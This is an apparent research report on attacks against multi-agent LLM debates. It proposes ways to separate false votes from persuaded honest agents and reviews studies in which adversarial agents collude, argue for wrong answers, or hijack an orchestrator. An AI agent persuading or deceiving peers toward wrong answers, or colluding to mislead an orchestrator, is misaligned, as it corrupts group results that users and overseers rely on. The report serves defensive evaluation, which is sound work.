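# Telling belief contamination apart from vote corruption in groups of AI agents

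## Where an adversary can act in a group of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task under its own instructions, sometimes with its own tools. Developers often put several agents on one question, let them read each other's reasoning and then combine their answers. Researchers call this multi-agent debate. Developers hope that the agents will make different mistakes and that discussion will catch some of them.

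All of this assumes that every agent is trying to answer correctly. An agent with a different aim can vote for a wrong answer or persuade other agents to believe it. The group may reach the same wrong answer either way, but the remedies differ. A designer who identifies a false vote can discount it. A persuaded agent votes in good faith, so a rule that excludes liars still counts its vote.

### The debate protocol

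Most experiments use some version of a format that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Every agent receives the same question and answers it alone.
2. Each agent's answer goes to the other agents, usually with the reasoning behind it.
3. Each agent reads those messages and answers again. It may keep its old answer or change it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, rarely more than five.
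5. An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual answers into one group answer, takes the final answers and produces the result.

The aggregation rule is usually a head count in which the most common answer wins, but another model can also make the decision. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on debates, uses an orchestrator, a separate model that reads the final answers and the evidence for them. In one test case, three of five agents had retrieved forged documents and named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. The orchestrator judged the evidence for that name unreliable and returned the right one, whereas a head count would have chosen the wrong name by 3 to 2.

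A hostile member of the group cannot influence the other agents at step 1, because they have not yet read anything from it. It can act through its messages at step 2 and its own vote at step 5. Attackers can also forge documents or take control of the orchestrator. When Liu and colleagues instructed the orchestrator to ignore the agents and return a chosen wrong answer, the attack succeeded every time. But these attacks require access that an ordinary member does not have, and preventing them depends more on ordinary computer security than on a better voting rule.

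### Honest agents, adversarial agents and beliefs

An honest agent tries to answer correctly, whether or not it succeeds. An adversarial agent is a member of the group that works toward a wrong group answer. An agent's belief is the answer it gives when asked, or the probability it gives for an answer. "Belief" here refers only to this behaviour, not to inner experience.

Vote corruption is the harm adversarial agents do with their own votes, without changing honest agents' answers. Belief contamination is the harm they do by changing honest agents' answers. Under these definitions, an honest agent that changes its answer under an adversary's influence is still honest, even if its new answer is wrong.

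### A nine-agent example

Suppose nine agents, seven honest and two adversarial, decide a question by majority vote. Six of the honest agents start with the right answer, and one starts with a wrong answer through an ordinary mistake. The adversarial agents back that same wrong answer. The table gives the votes for the right answer first, then those for the wrong one.

| Honest agents persuaded | All nine votes | Without the adversaries' votes |
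|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 3 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 2 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

If the adversaries persuade no one, the right answer wins 6 to 3, and their two false votes don't change the outcome. Each honest agent they persuade shifts the margin by two, because it leaves one side and joins the other. If they persuade two, the wrong answer wins 5 to 4, but removing the adversaries' votes restores the right answer, 4 to 3. If they persuade three, even perfect detection of the adversaries comes too late, because the wrong answer wins 4 to 3 among the honest agents alone.

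In the case with two persuaded agents, blame is hard to assign because the adversaries used both persuasion and false votes, and the attack needed both. The vote would have been 6 to 3 without the persuasion and 4 to 3 without the false votes, and the attack would have failed either way. Separating the two contributions requires comparing four tallies, with neither method, each method alone, and both together.

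The final count also doesn't show how it was reached. If the honest agents had split 4 to 3 on their own, two false votes would have produced the same 4 to 5 result without any persuasion. As well as the count, an analyst needs the agents' first answers and preferably the results of private probes, which are questions put to one agent and whose replies the other agents never see.

### Honest errors that look like attacks

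The mistaken honest agent in the example votes exactly as the adversaries do. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) covers both kinds of agent with the term "Byzantine", which in distributed computing describes components that fail in arbitrary ways. The paper applies it to any agent that sends unreliable information. Such an agent is either faulty, meaning that it follows the protocol but makes mistakes, or adversarial, and the other agents cannot tell which.

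Honest error can also spread through discussion. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran three-agent debates in which some agents had read a false passage about the question and none meant to deceive. They compared each debate with a majority vote over three independent answers, with the same number of misinformed agents. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral-judgment questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The misinformed agent won over peers that would otherwise have outvoted it. It did so by dissenting more often. A peer that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than it adopted any other dissenter's. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 percentage points.

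Agents can lead each other to wrong answers even without an adversary or a false passage. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B debate hard mathematics problems. After the first exchange of messages, the agents changed their answers only 12% of the time, but 89% of those changes ended on a wrong answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents most often abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it at the start. An analyst who blames the adversary for every change to a wrong answer will therefore overcount the changes the adversary caused. To correct for this, the analyst can run the same task without the attack (a clean run) and see how many honest agents go wrong anyway.

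Shared flaws in training can imitate vote corruption in much the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 items, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The models never communicated. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

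n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors (φ), the panel carries as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. Someone who saw only the 51 unanimous errors might reasonably suspect collusion.

Models with a common origin are especially prone to making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, so two models that both erred would agree a third of the time by chance. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Mixing model families only partly helps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from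 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

### Early experiments with a persuasive adversary

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, put one adversary in debates with two honest agents. They gave the adversary a wrong answer, told it to convince the others and reminded it of its position after every round. Each debate ran for three rounds and ended in a majority vote, in which the adversary also voted. They tested five models, each debating copies of itself, on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

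The team scored each attack by how much the majority vote's accuracy and the other agents' agreement with the adversary changed between the first round and the last. They considered an attack successful if accuracy fell and agreement rose. This happened with GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where accuracy fell by 0.256 and agreement rose by 0.401. With GPT-4o on the same questions, the attack failed, as accuracy rose by 0.026 and agreement fell by 0.104. Overall, the adversary reduced the groups' accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%.

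These scores show that the attack did harm, but it is much less clear from them how, because the adversary's own vote counts toward the accuracy score. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate the effect of that vote in an appendix. If three honest agents are each right with probability 0.8, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If an agent that is always wrong replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both remaining honest agents are right. This happens with probability 0.8² = 0.64, a drop of 0.256 even though the adversary has persuaded no one.

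By coincidence, GPT-3.5 showed exactly the same fall on TruthfulQA, where the honest agents did change their answers. Their own accuracy dropped from 0.555 in the first round to 0.283 in the last. The same fall can therefore come from the vote alone or from agents changing their answers during debate.

GPT-4o's results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, are stranger. The majority's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.75, while the honest agents' accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.835. The adversary gave the right answer a third of the time at first, despite its instructions, but it followed them more closely as the debate went on, and its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.16. Most of the group's loss of accuracy therefore probably came from the adversary's vote. Agreement with the adversary also fell, and the team's key to the scores attributes a fall in both accuracy and agreement to "some other cause".

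The agreement score compares two rounds of the same attacked debate, so it includes any drift toward the adversary's answer that would have happened without the attack. The honest agents' accuracy by round is a better guide to belief contamination, but it also needs a comparison run without the attack, for the same reason.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested longer debates and larger groups. In debates of up to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost accuracy from round to round at a similar rate. This is roughly what one would expect if extra agents dilute a false vote but do little to prevent persuasion.

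Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) later found damage on the same scale. In *When collaboration fails*, they report that one persuasive agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or warning the agents in their instructions did not reliably help. Letting the adversary retrieve documents could increase the damage, because the documents made flawed arguments more credible even when the retrieval was poor. The drop in accuracy could again come from either belief contamination or vote corruption. The rise in wrong consensus more likely reflects belief contamination, since a single false vote does not bring other agents into agreement.

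*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the doubt by scoring only the honest agents' final answers. It put one adversary among three honest agents, so the adversary could do harm only by changing the honest agents' answers. Without an attack, 68.9% of those answers were correct. Versions of the attacks by Amayuelas and colleagues and by Kraidia and colleagues lowered this to 57.8% and 56.4%, respectively, and an adversary that Ju and colleagues trained for the purpose lowered it to 25.4%. Persuasion alone can therefore do great damage. However, these experiments used different models and questions from those of Amayuelas and Kraidia, so the figures do not show how much of the original losses came from persuasion.

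*MADBench* reports a case near the other extreme, in which Liu and colleagues had three of five agents collude on one wrong answer. With GPT-4o, the group's answer turned wrong on 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly in the clean run, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that started out right switched to a wrong answer. Under a majority vote, the colluders would have won every question on which all three gave the same wrong answer, so the orchestrator resisted them most of the time. With GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, the group's answer turned wrong on 3.28% of the questions it had answered correctly in the clean run.

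Honest agents can also abandon a correct answer without adopting the colluders' answer. In one GPT-4o debate about the highest-grossing film of all time, both honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*, while the three colluders insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. By the end, one honest agent called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous, and the orchestrator chose the colluders' answer.

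## Splitting the damage into false votes and changed beliefs

An analyst who has a clean run and an attacked run of the same question, with every agent's final answer on record, can separate the two kinds of harm by recounting the votes. The honest agents' answers can come from either run, and the adversaries' votes can go into the count or stay out of it. That makes four tallies:

| Honest agents' answers | Without the adversaries' votes | With the adversaries' votes |
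|---|---|---|
| From the clean run | E₀₀ | E₀₁ |
| From the attacked run | E₁₀ | E₁₁ |

Each E is the share of questions that the group gets wrong. The first subscript is 1 if the honest answers come from the attacked run, and the second is 1 if the adversaries' votes count. E₁₁ is the error rate under the actual attack, and E₀₀ is the honest agents' error rate when nobody interferes. E₀₁ is the error rate when the adversaries vote but never speak, which the analyst calculates by adding their votes from the attacked run to the honest answers from the clean run. E₁₀ is the error rate when the adversaries speak but their votes are not counted.

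### Vote effect, belief effect and interaction

The vote effect, V, is the damage that false votes do when the honest answers stay as they were. The belief effect, B, is the damage that changed honest answers do when the false votes don't count. The interaction, I, is the rest of the damage:

V = E₀₁ − E₀₀

B = E₁₀ − E₀₀

I = E₁₁ − E₀₁ − E₁₀ + E₀₀

The three always add up to the total damage, E₁₁ − E₀₀. For each tally, the analyst scores every question as e(q) = 1 if the group answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and ½ if there is a tie that a coin toss would settle. The average over Q questions is E = (1/Q) Σ e(q). Ties need a rule because excluding the adversaries often leaves an even number of votes.

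When the group decides by counting votes, these calculations need no further model calls. They assume that the adversaries would have voted the same way whatever the honest agents answered. An adversary that saw different honest answers might have backed a different wrong answer, in which case E₀₁ would understate the damage that false votes alone could do.

Existing experiments fill in part of the table. Ju and colleagues scored only the honest agents' answers, so the 43.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy that their trained adversary caused is a belief effect.

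The formulas follow from the definitions of the two harms. They are not a standard measure in debate research, but epidemiologists use a more general version. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) divides the effect of an exposure on a disease into four parts, according to whether the effect runs through an intermediate condition and whether it requires both the exposure and the condition. If the attack is the exposure and the changed honest answers are the intermediate condition, three of the parts are V, B and I. The fourth part covers cases in which the condition is present without the exposure, and it is zero for debates because a clean run contains no answers that the attack changed.

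### When the attack needs both

The table below applies the formulas to the group of nine agents with two adversaries. Each tally lists the votes for the right answer first. The first two rows start from the original split, in which six of the seven honest agents are right, and the last two start from a closer split. In all four rows, the honest agents would have kept their starting answers in a clean run.

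| Honest agents in the clean run | Persuaded | Clean run, with adversaries | Attacked run, without adversaries | Attacked run, with adversaries | V | B | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 2 | 6 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 to 1 | 3 | 6 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 3 | 1 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

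With two persuaded agents and a 6 to 1 start, the damage is pure interaction, because the attack needed both routes. Ikram and VanderWeele describe a medical case with the same structure. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the oesophagus heals.

Any division of such a loss between the two causes depends on a convention. If an analyst starts from the attacked run and removes the false votes, the right answer returns, so the analyst might attribute the whole loss to the votes. This calculation, E₁₁ − E₁₀, gives V + I. Another analyst could start from the same run, restore the honest agents' original answers and attribute the whole loss to persuasion, because E₁₁ − E₀₁ gives B + I. Each calculation correctly answers a different question, but together they count one lost answer twice. *Causal Mediation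 Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls a direct effect "pure" when the intermediate condition is as it would be without the exposure, and "total" when it is as it would be with the exposure. In the first row of the table, the pure vote effect is 0 and the total vote effect is 1. Splitting the interaction equally would give each cause half, but that is also a convention. Publishing I as a separate number is safer.

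When the interaction I is 1, a designer can save the answer by blocking either route. When I is −1, as in the last row, the designer has to block both, because either one alone is enough to make the answer wrong.

Averages can hide this. Suppose an attack on 100 questions produces ten cases like the first row and ten like the last. The averages are V = 0.1, B = 0.1 and I = 0, the same as if false votes had caused ten losses and persuasion had caused ten others. In the first situation, a defence against either false votes or persuasion would save the same ten questions, those where the attack needed both routes. In the second, each defence would save a different ten. An evaluation should therefore report the number of questions with each pattern as well as the three averages.

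The belief effect can also cancel itself out. Nilayam and colleagues compared three honest copies of GPT-4.1 with a group in which one copy was adversarial, on hard mathematics problems. The honest agents finished with the same number of correct answers in both groups, but the adversary anchored some debates on a plausible wrong answer and, in others, stopped the honest agents from changing right answers to wrong ones, as they tended to do among themselves. An average belief effect near zero can therefore mean either that the adversary persuaded nobody or that its harm and accidental help balanced.

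### A similar comparison with defences

In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied two defences in the same two-by-two pattern. In each group, three honest and two adversarial agents talked for three rounds and then took a majority vote. If the adversaries persuade just one honest agent, the wrong answer wins 3 to 2.

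Their system, STAR, has a verifier model check every sentence an agent writes. If an agent's errors pass a threshold, STAR flags the agent as suspicious, adds corrections to its messages and leaves its vote out of the final count. The team also tested the corrections and the vote exclusion separately, on three sets of 400 questions, with three models and two versions of the attack.

Averaged over all 18 combinations, the groups answered 33.0% of questions correctly with no defence. Excluding suspicious votes raised this to 45.0%, correcting messages raised it to 63.8%, and doing both raised it to 69.8%. Correcting messages helped much more than excluding votes, which suggests that changed beliefs did more of the damage. The separate gains of 12.0 and 30.8 points add up to 42.8, but the two defences together gained only 36.8, as one would expect if a fair number of attacks needed both false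 votes and changed beliefs to succeed, so that either defence was enough to stop them.

The figures are only a rough guide to V, B and I, because the defences don't exactly undo the two harms. STAR identified more than 70% of the adversaries but not all of them, and it can also exclude an honest agent that repeats a false claim. Its verifier supplies facts that the honest agents may never have known, so it can also help correct mistakes that the adversaries didn't cause.

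### Inverted actions in a Stag Hunt

A direct way to separate choices from votes is to let every agent choose freely and then tamper with the result. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) did this with Stag Hunt games in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. Each player either joins a stag hunt, which succeeds only if enough players join, or catches a hare alone. In the main setting, five copies of one model played, and the hunt needed at least three of them to succeed. Choosing stag earned 4 points if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while choosing hare always earned 2. The agents reported in a fixed order, and each could read all earlier reports.

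After certain agents had chosen, the simulator changed stag to hare or hare to stag. It then had the same model write a reason for the new action. Later agents saw only the altered report, and the game counted the altered action. None of these agents had a hostile aim or knew which reports were false. The researchers kept both the original and the public actions, so they could compute success from either.

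When the simulator altered one of the five agents, the hunt succeeded in 97.2% of rounds, whether measured by the agents' original choices or by their public actions. When it altered four, success was 77.8% by the original choices and 12.3% by the public actions. Much of this gap follows arithmetically from the inversions. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator inverts three or more of those choices, at most two stag choices remain and the hunt fails. With four agents inverted, the public hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four originally chose hare.

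The 77.8% comes from the same corrupted games as the 12.3%, so it is not the result of a clean run. Only the first speaker in the first round chose before seeing any report. Every later choice could have been a reaction to false reports, and an agent that expected the hunt to fail because of them would have had good reason to choose hare. Its original choice would then already reflect the harm to its beliefs. Computing success from original choices undoes only the final inversion of the counted actions, so any earlier influence remains. The gap of 65.5 points is therefore closest to V + I, the effect of the false actions on agents that have already heard the false reports.

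The study did not run the same groups of five without altered agents, so it has no true baseline for them. Still, success by original choices fell from 97.2% to 77.8%, which suggests that the false reports changed what agents chose. A regression on the honest agents' choices also suggests this, since an agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports it had seen showed stag than when none did. Liu, Dalton and colleagues treat this as an association rather than proof of a cause, because agents in the same game share much of their history.

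Two more conditions would complete the four-tally table. In one, agents would read the altered reports while the game counted their original actions, which would isolate the effect on beliefs. In the other, agents would read true reports while the game counted altered actions. Liu, Dalton and colleagues propose the first for future work.

### Colluding agents and a model that decides

In the *MADBench* test with three colluders among five GPT-4o agents, the attack success rate was 28.30% and the honest agents' correct-to-wrong rate was 3.26%, but the two rates have different denominators. The attack success rate is a share of the tasks that the group got right in the clean run. The correct-to-wrong rate is a share of the honest agents whose first answer in the attacked run was right. The test used 100 questions, and the percentages fit 15 of 53 tasks and 3 of 92 agents. If those are the counts,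 then in at least 12 of the 15 lost tasks, the group's answer turned wrong without any honest agent being scored as going from right to wrong.

Neither rate measures the attack's net effect. The attack success rate leaves out tasks that the group got wrong in the clean run, including any that it got right under attack. The correct-to-wrong rate doesn't subtract the clean-run rate, although agents sometimes drop a correct answer even when no peer has spoken to them. Chance differences between two runs can also look like successful attacks. When the three compromised agents had another goal, such as running up costs or opening a forbidden file, the group's answer still turned wrong on 1.89% to 3.77% of the tasks, which would be one or two out of 53. The 28.30% is far above this background rate.

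The losses without switches occur when the colluders mislead the orchestrator directly, which still counts as vote corruption because the honest agents' answers are unchanged. But the analyst now has to rerun the orchestrator to leave out a vote, rather than subtract it. This takes one run on the honest agents' reports alone and another on their clean-run reports with the colluders' reports added. Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not report the tallies from these two runs, so their figures suggest a large vote effect without measuring it.

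An orchestrator is sometimes no safer than a head count. Under an orchestrator, one colluder among five agents turned 14.81% of correct answers wrong, and two turned 16.98% wrong. In a head count, one false vote can change the result only when the other four agents are closely divided. The orchestrator did much better when the adversaries disagreed. Three adversaries that each picked a wrong answer independently succeeded on 11.32% of tasks, compared with 28.30% for three colluders. Longer debates made little difference, with attacks succeeding on 26.92% of tasks after two rounds and 33.33% after three.

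### Honest agents that retreat to "inconclusive"

The debate about the highest-grossing film shows a gap in the correct-to-wrong rate, because both honest agents gave up *Avatar* without adopting the colluders' answer. The orchestrator justified choosing *Avengers: Endgame* by pointing out that three agents agreed on it.

The rate counts changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, but it is unclear from the definition whether "inconclusive" counts as wrong. If it does, this one debate would account for two of the three switches that the percentage implies. If it doesn't, the rate leaves out this debate and possibly others like it, and 3.26% would be a lower limit on how many honest agents lost the right answer.

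Another debate on the same question, in which the adversaries attacked independently, suggests that the retreat mattered. By the end, all three adversaries named *Titanic*, so three reports again agreed on a wrong film. This time both honest agents still said *Avatar*, one citing the film's revenue, and the orchestrator sided with them because of the evidence. One pair of debates can't establish the cause, since the adversaries' instructions and messages also differed. But an agent that withdraws a correct answer removes evidence the orchestrator could have used. In a head count, a withdrawal would shift the margin by one vote, half as much as a switch, so an evaluation should record the two separately.

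### Newer models

The same test with three colluders had much less effect on newer models. The group's answer turned wrong on 6.90% of the previously correct tasks with GPT-5 and on 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. These percentages match 4 of 58 tasks and 2 of 61, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also within the background range from tests where the adversaries had other goals, although those tests used GPT-4o.

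Liu, Zhang and colleagues changed the model in every role at once. A better orchestrator may have recognized the false reports, or more capable honest agents may have defended the right answer with stronger evidence. The colluders also used the stronger model, which could have made them more persuasive or less willing to follow their instructions. The correct-to-wrong rate would help separate these explanations, but the published figures cover only GPT-4o. Upgrading only the orchestrator would be even more informative.

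### Empty seats or honest replacements

All of these measures depend on whether the clean run removes the adversaries or replaces them with honest agents. In the nine-agent example, the seven honest agents could debate alone or with two more honest agents. *MADBench* replaces the adversaries, so its clean run has five honest agents, and its attack gives three of them hostile instructions.

When adversaries fill honest agents' seats, the measured damage includes the loss of those agents. Adding an empty seat to the three-agent calculation by Amayuelas and colleagues shows how much this loss can matter. In this calculation, the question has two possible answers, each honest agent is right with probability 0.8, and the adversary persuades nobody.

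| Who votes | Probability that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Three honest agents | 0.896 |
| Two honest agents, with a coin toss for ties | 0.80 |
| Two honest agents and one adversary | 0.64 |

The attack does 0.256 of damage measured against a group of three honest agents, and 0.16 measured against a group of two. The difference of 0.096 comes from losing the third agent's honest vote, and would occur even if that agent were absent.

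Replacing the adversary with an honest agent in the comparison group affects beliefs as well as votes, because the replacement also contributes arguments. The measured damage therefore depends partly on the quality of the replacement. In the experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, the same adversary appeared far more harmful when the replacement came from a different model family than when it was another copy of the defenders' own model.

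Statisticians face a related choice when they ask how much bad data an estimate can withstand. They can add bad points to a good sample or replace good points with bad ones, and *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces both versions to a 1983 paper by Donoho and Huber. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) reports that some statisticians prefer replacement because it is arguably closer to how real data go wrong. Both papers cite later work that relates the two versions mathematically, so for many estimators the choice matters little. There is no such general conversion for debates, because both statistical versions concern the worst that bad points can do, while the average damage in a debate also depends on how good the missing agents would have been.

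Empty seats are better for separating vote corruption from belief contamination, because everything in V, B and I then comes from something the adversaries added. They also match the threat to an open group that outsiders can join. However, a smaller group has a different discussion, with fewer messages to read. Filled seats match the threat of an attacker taking over an existing member, and they measure the full damage from that takeover.

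An evaluator who can afford a third run can do both. If E_full is the error rate with honest agents in every seat, then

E₁₁ − E_full = (E₀₀ − E_full) + V + B + I

The term in brackets is the harm from losing the honest agents, and the other three terms are the damage the adversaries did. In the three-seat example, the bracketed term is 0.096, V is 0.16, and B and I are zero.

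## Measuring flip rates

A flip is a change in an agent's answer between two points in a discussion. An analyst has to count flips to find out how many honest agents changed their answers, in which direction, and whether they would have done so anyway. The belief effect B does not show this, because it measures only how much damage changed answers do to the group's result.

### Three rates from the same counts

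Suppose a test produces N pairs of answers, one pair for each agent on each question, and the first answer is correct in C of them. Let CW be the number of flips from correct to wrong (harmful flips), WC the number from wrong to correct, and WW the number from one wrong answer to another. Three rates are in common use:

raw flip rate = (CW + WC + WW) / N

harmful-flip rate = CW / C

harmful share of flips = CW / (CW + WC + WW)

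The table applies them to three invented groups with 100 pairs each. All three groups have ten harmful flips.

| Group | Correct at first | CW | WC | WW | Raw flip rate | Harmful-flip rate | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 12.5% | 100% |

Each group looks worst on a different rate. Group A flips most often, but its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. Group B loses half of its correct answers but gains as many new ones, so its accuracy stays at 20%. Group C has the highest harmful share only because none of its agents corrects a mistake.

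The harmful-flip rate is the best suited to measuring belief contamination, because its denominator is fixed before the adversary sends a message. *MADBench*'s correct-to-wrong rate is a harmful-flip rate. The attack can change the denominator of the harmful share. If an adversary doubles every kind of flip, the harmful share stays the same even though twice as many agents switch from the right answer to a wrong one. None of the three rates shows what caused a flip.

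### How often agents flip on their own

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how much agents change their answers without any outside influence. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without communicating. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete records, giving 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from the same first answer:

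- **Self-reflection:** the agent saw its own previous answer and an instruction to reconsider the question.
- **Peers' answers:** the agent also saw the other four agents' answers.
- **Peers' reasoning:** the agent also saw the reasoning behind those answers.

None of the agents was adversarial. The raw flip rate was 36.98% in self-reflection, 46.85% with peers' answers and 50.56% with peers' reasoning. An experimenter who ran only the last condition might have attributed the flips to discussion, although more than a third of answers flipped in self-reflection, which involved no discussion.

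To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues excluded the 1,923 pairs that flipped in self-reflection. Of the remaining 3,277, 960 (29.30%) switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers, which the team calls strict conformity. Another 487 switched only after reading the peers' reasoning.

| Source of the flip | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong |
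|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning only | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Harmful flips are a minority in every row, but only 1,918 of the 5,200 pairs began with a correct answer that could be lost. Among those pairs, self-reflection alone had a harmful-flip rate of 23.6%. Agents then replaced 20.1% of the 1,466 remaining correct answers with a peer's wrong answer. Without a control, an evaluator who found such rates in an attacked debate could easily blame an adversary for them.

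The number of helpful flips depends on how many peers have the right answer. Among the agents that began wrong and kept their answer in self-reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer. When Hao and colleagues set the peers' answers for a sample of such agents, accuracy rose from 5.6% with no correct peer among four to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. They also found that, after adjusting for how many peers backed each agent's first answer, initially wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer about 9 percentage points more often than initially correct agents adopted a wrong one.

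These individual gains did not make the majority vote more accurate than it was with self-reflection. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.22% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after either self-reflection or peers' reasoning, though peers' reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with self-reflection, it corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong.

### Unstable models and unstable controls

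The self-reflection rate varies so much between models that each model needs its own baseline. On MMLU-Pro it was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus flipped less often, 47.83% of the time, when it could see its peers' answers. Subtracting its self-reflection rate from that figure would give a peer effect of minus 26 points, yet the published counts imply that about 39% of its stable answers switched to a peer's answer. The corresponding figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about 22%. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' answers may make a model that flips often more stable, while also pulling it toward the group.

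The direction of the flips varied less. In all eight combinations of model and test, agents that adopted a peer's answer went from wrong to correct at least as often as from correct to wrong. GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro was the only combination with enough flips to rule out an even split.

The wording of the control also affects the flip rate. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Three independent first answers to the same prompt disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons, even with the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, set to zero.

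This variability makes the 29.30% figure somewhat less reliable. Suppose an agent keeps its answer 80% of the time each time it is asked again. It will usually pass a single self-reflection test, then flip 20% of the time on the next call whether or not it sees its peers' answers. If its new answer matches a peer's, the method counts the flip as conformity. A second self-reflection call for the stable agents would show how often this happens. The method can also miss real conformity, because a single chance flip during self-reflection excludes an agent that its peers might have persuaded.

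### An instruction that blocked good and bad influence

Hao and colleagues next tried to reduce conformity by instructing agents to re-evaluate the question first and to change their answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because other agents disagreed. In one test, the team used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and kept it after self-reflection. Among the fifth of these agents most at risk, the instruction reduced harmful adoption by 13.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Because no agent in this test started with a wrong answer, the test could not show whether the instruction also blocks corrections.

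A working system has no answer key, so in a more realistic test the team ranked all 5,200 pairs by how likely the agent was to adopt a peer's answer and gave the instruction to the top fifth. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +2.0. The ranking was much better at predicting whether an agent would switch than whether the switch would do harm.

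The 95% interval for the drop in beneficial adoption reaches zero, so that drop could be due to chance. But a much larger experiment in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found a clear trade-off between resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones. It exposed 23 models to scripted peers that unanimously gave either a wrong or a right answer. On MMLU, the strongest published instruction against conformity helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Making the models reason step by step before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects where they could work out the answer, such as mathematics, but changed neither by much in subjects that depend on recall.

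An agent that ignores all other agents has a harmful-flip rate near zero, so a low rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the evaluator also reports how many wrong answers the agents corrected.

### The cost of replacing an honest agent

Nilayam and colleagues ran debates on hard mathematics problems with and without an adversary. Each debate had two honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B and a third agent, which was another honest copy, an honest gpt-oss-120b or an adversarial gpt-oss-120b. The adversary had instructions to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it briefly.

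Their main measure, the harmful-revision rate, is the share of flips that end on a wrong answer, or (CW + WW) / (CW + WC + WW). It is broader than the harmful share defined above because it includes flips from one wrong answer to another. In the table, the three middle columns describe the first exchange of messages, and the last column gives the honest Llama agents' accuracy after five rounds.

| Third agent | Answers that changed | Changes that ended wrong | Changed and ended wrong, of all answers | Final accuracy |
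|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

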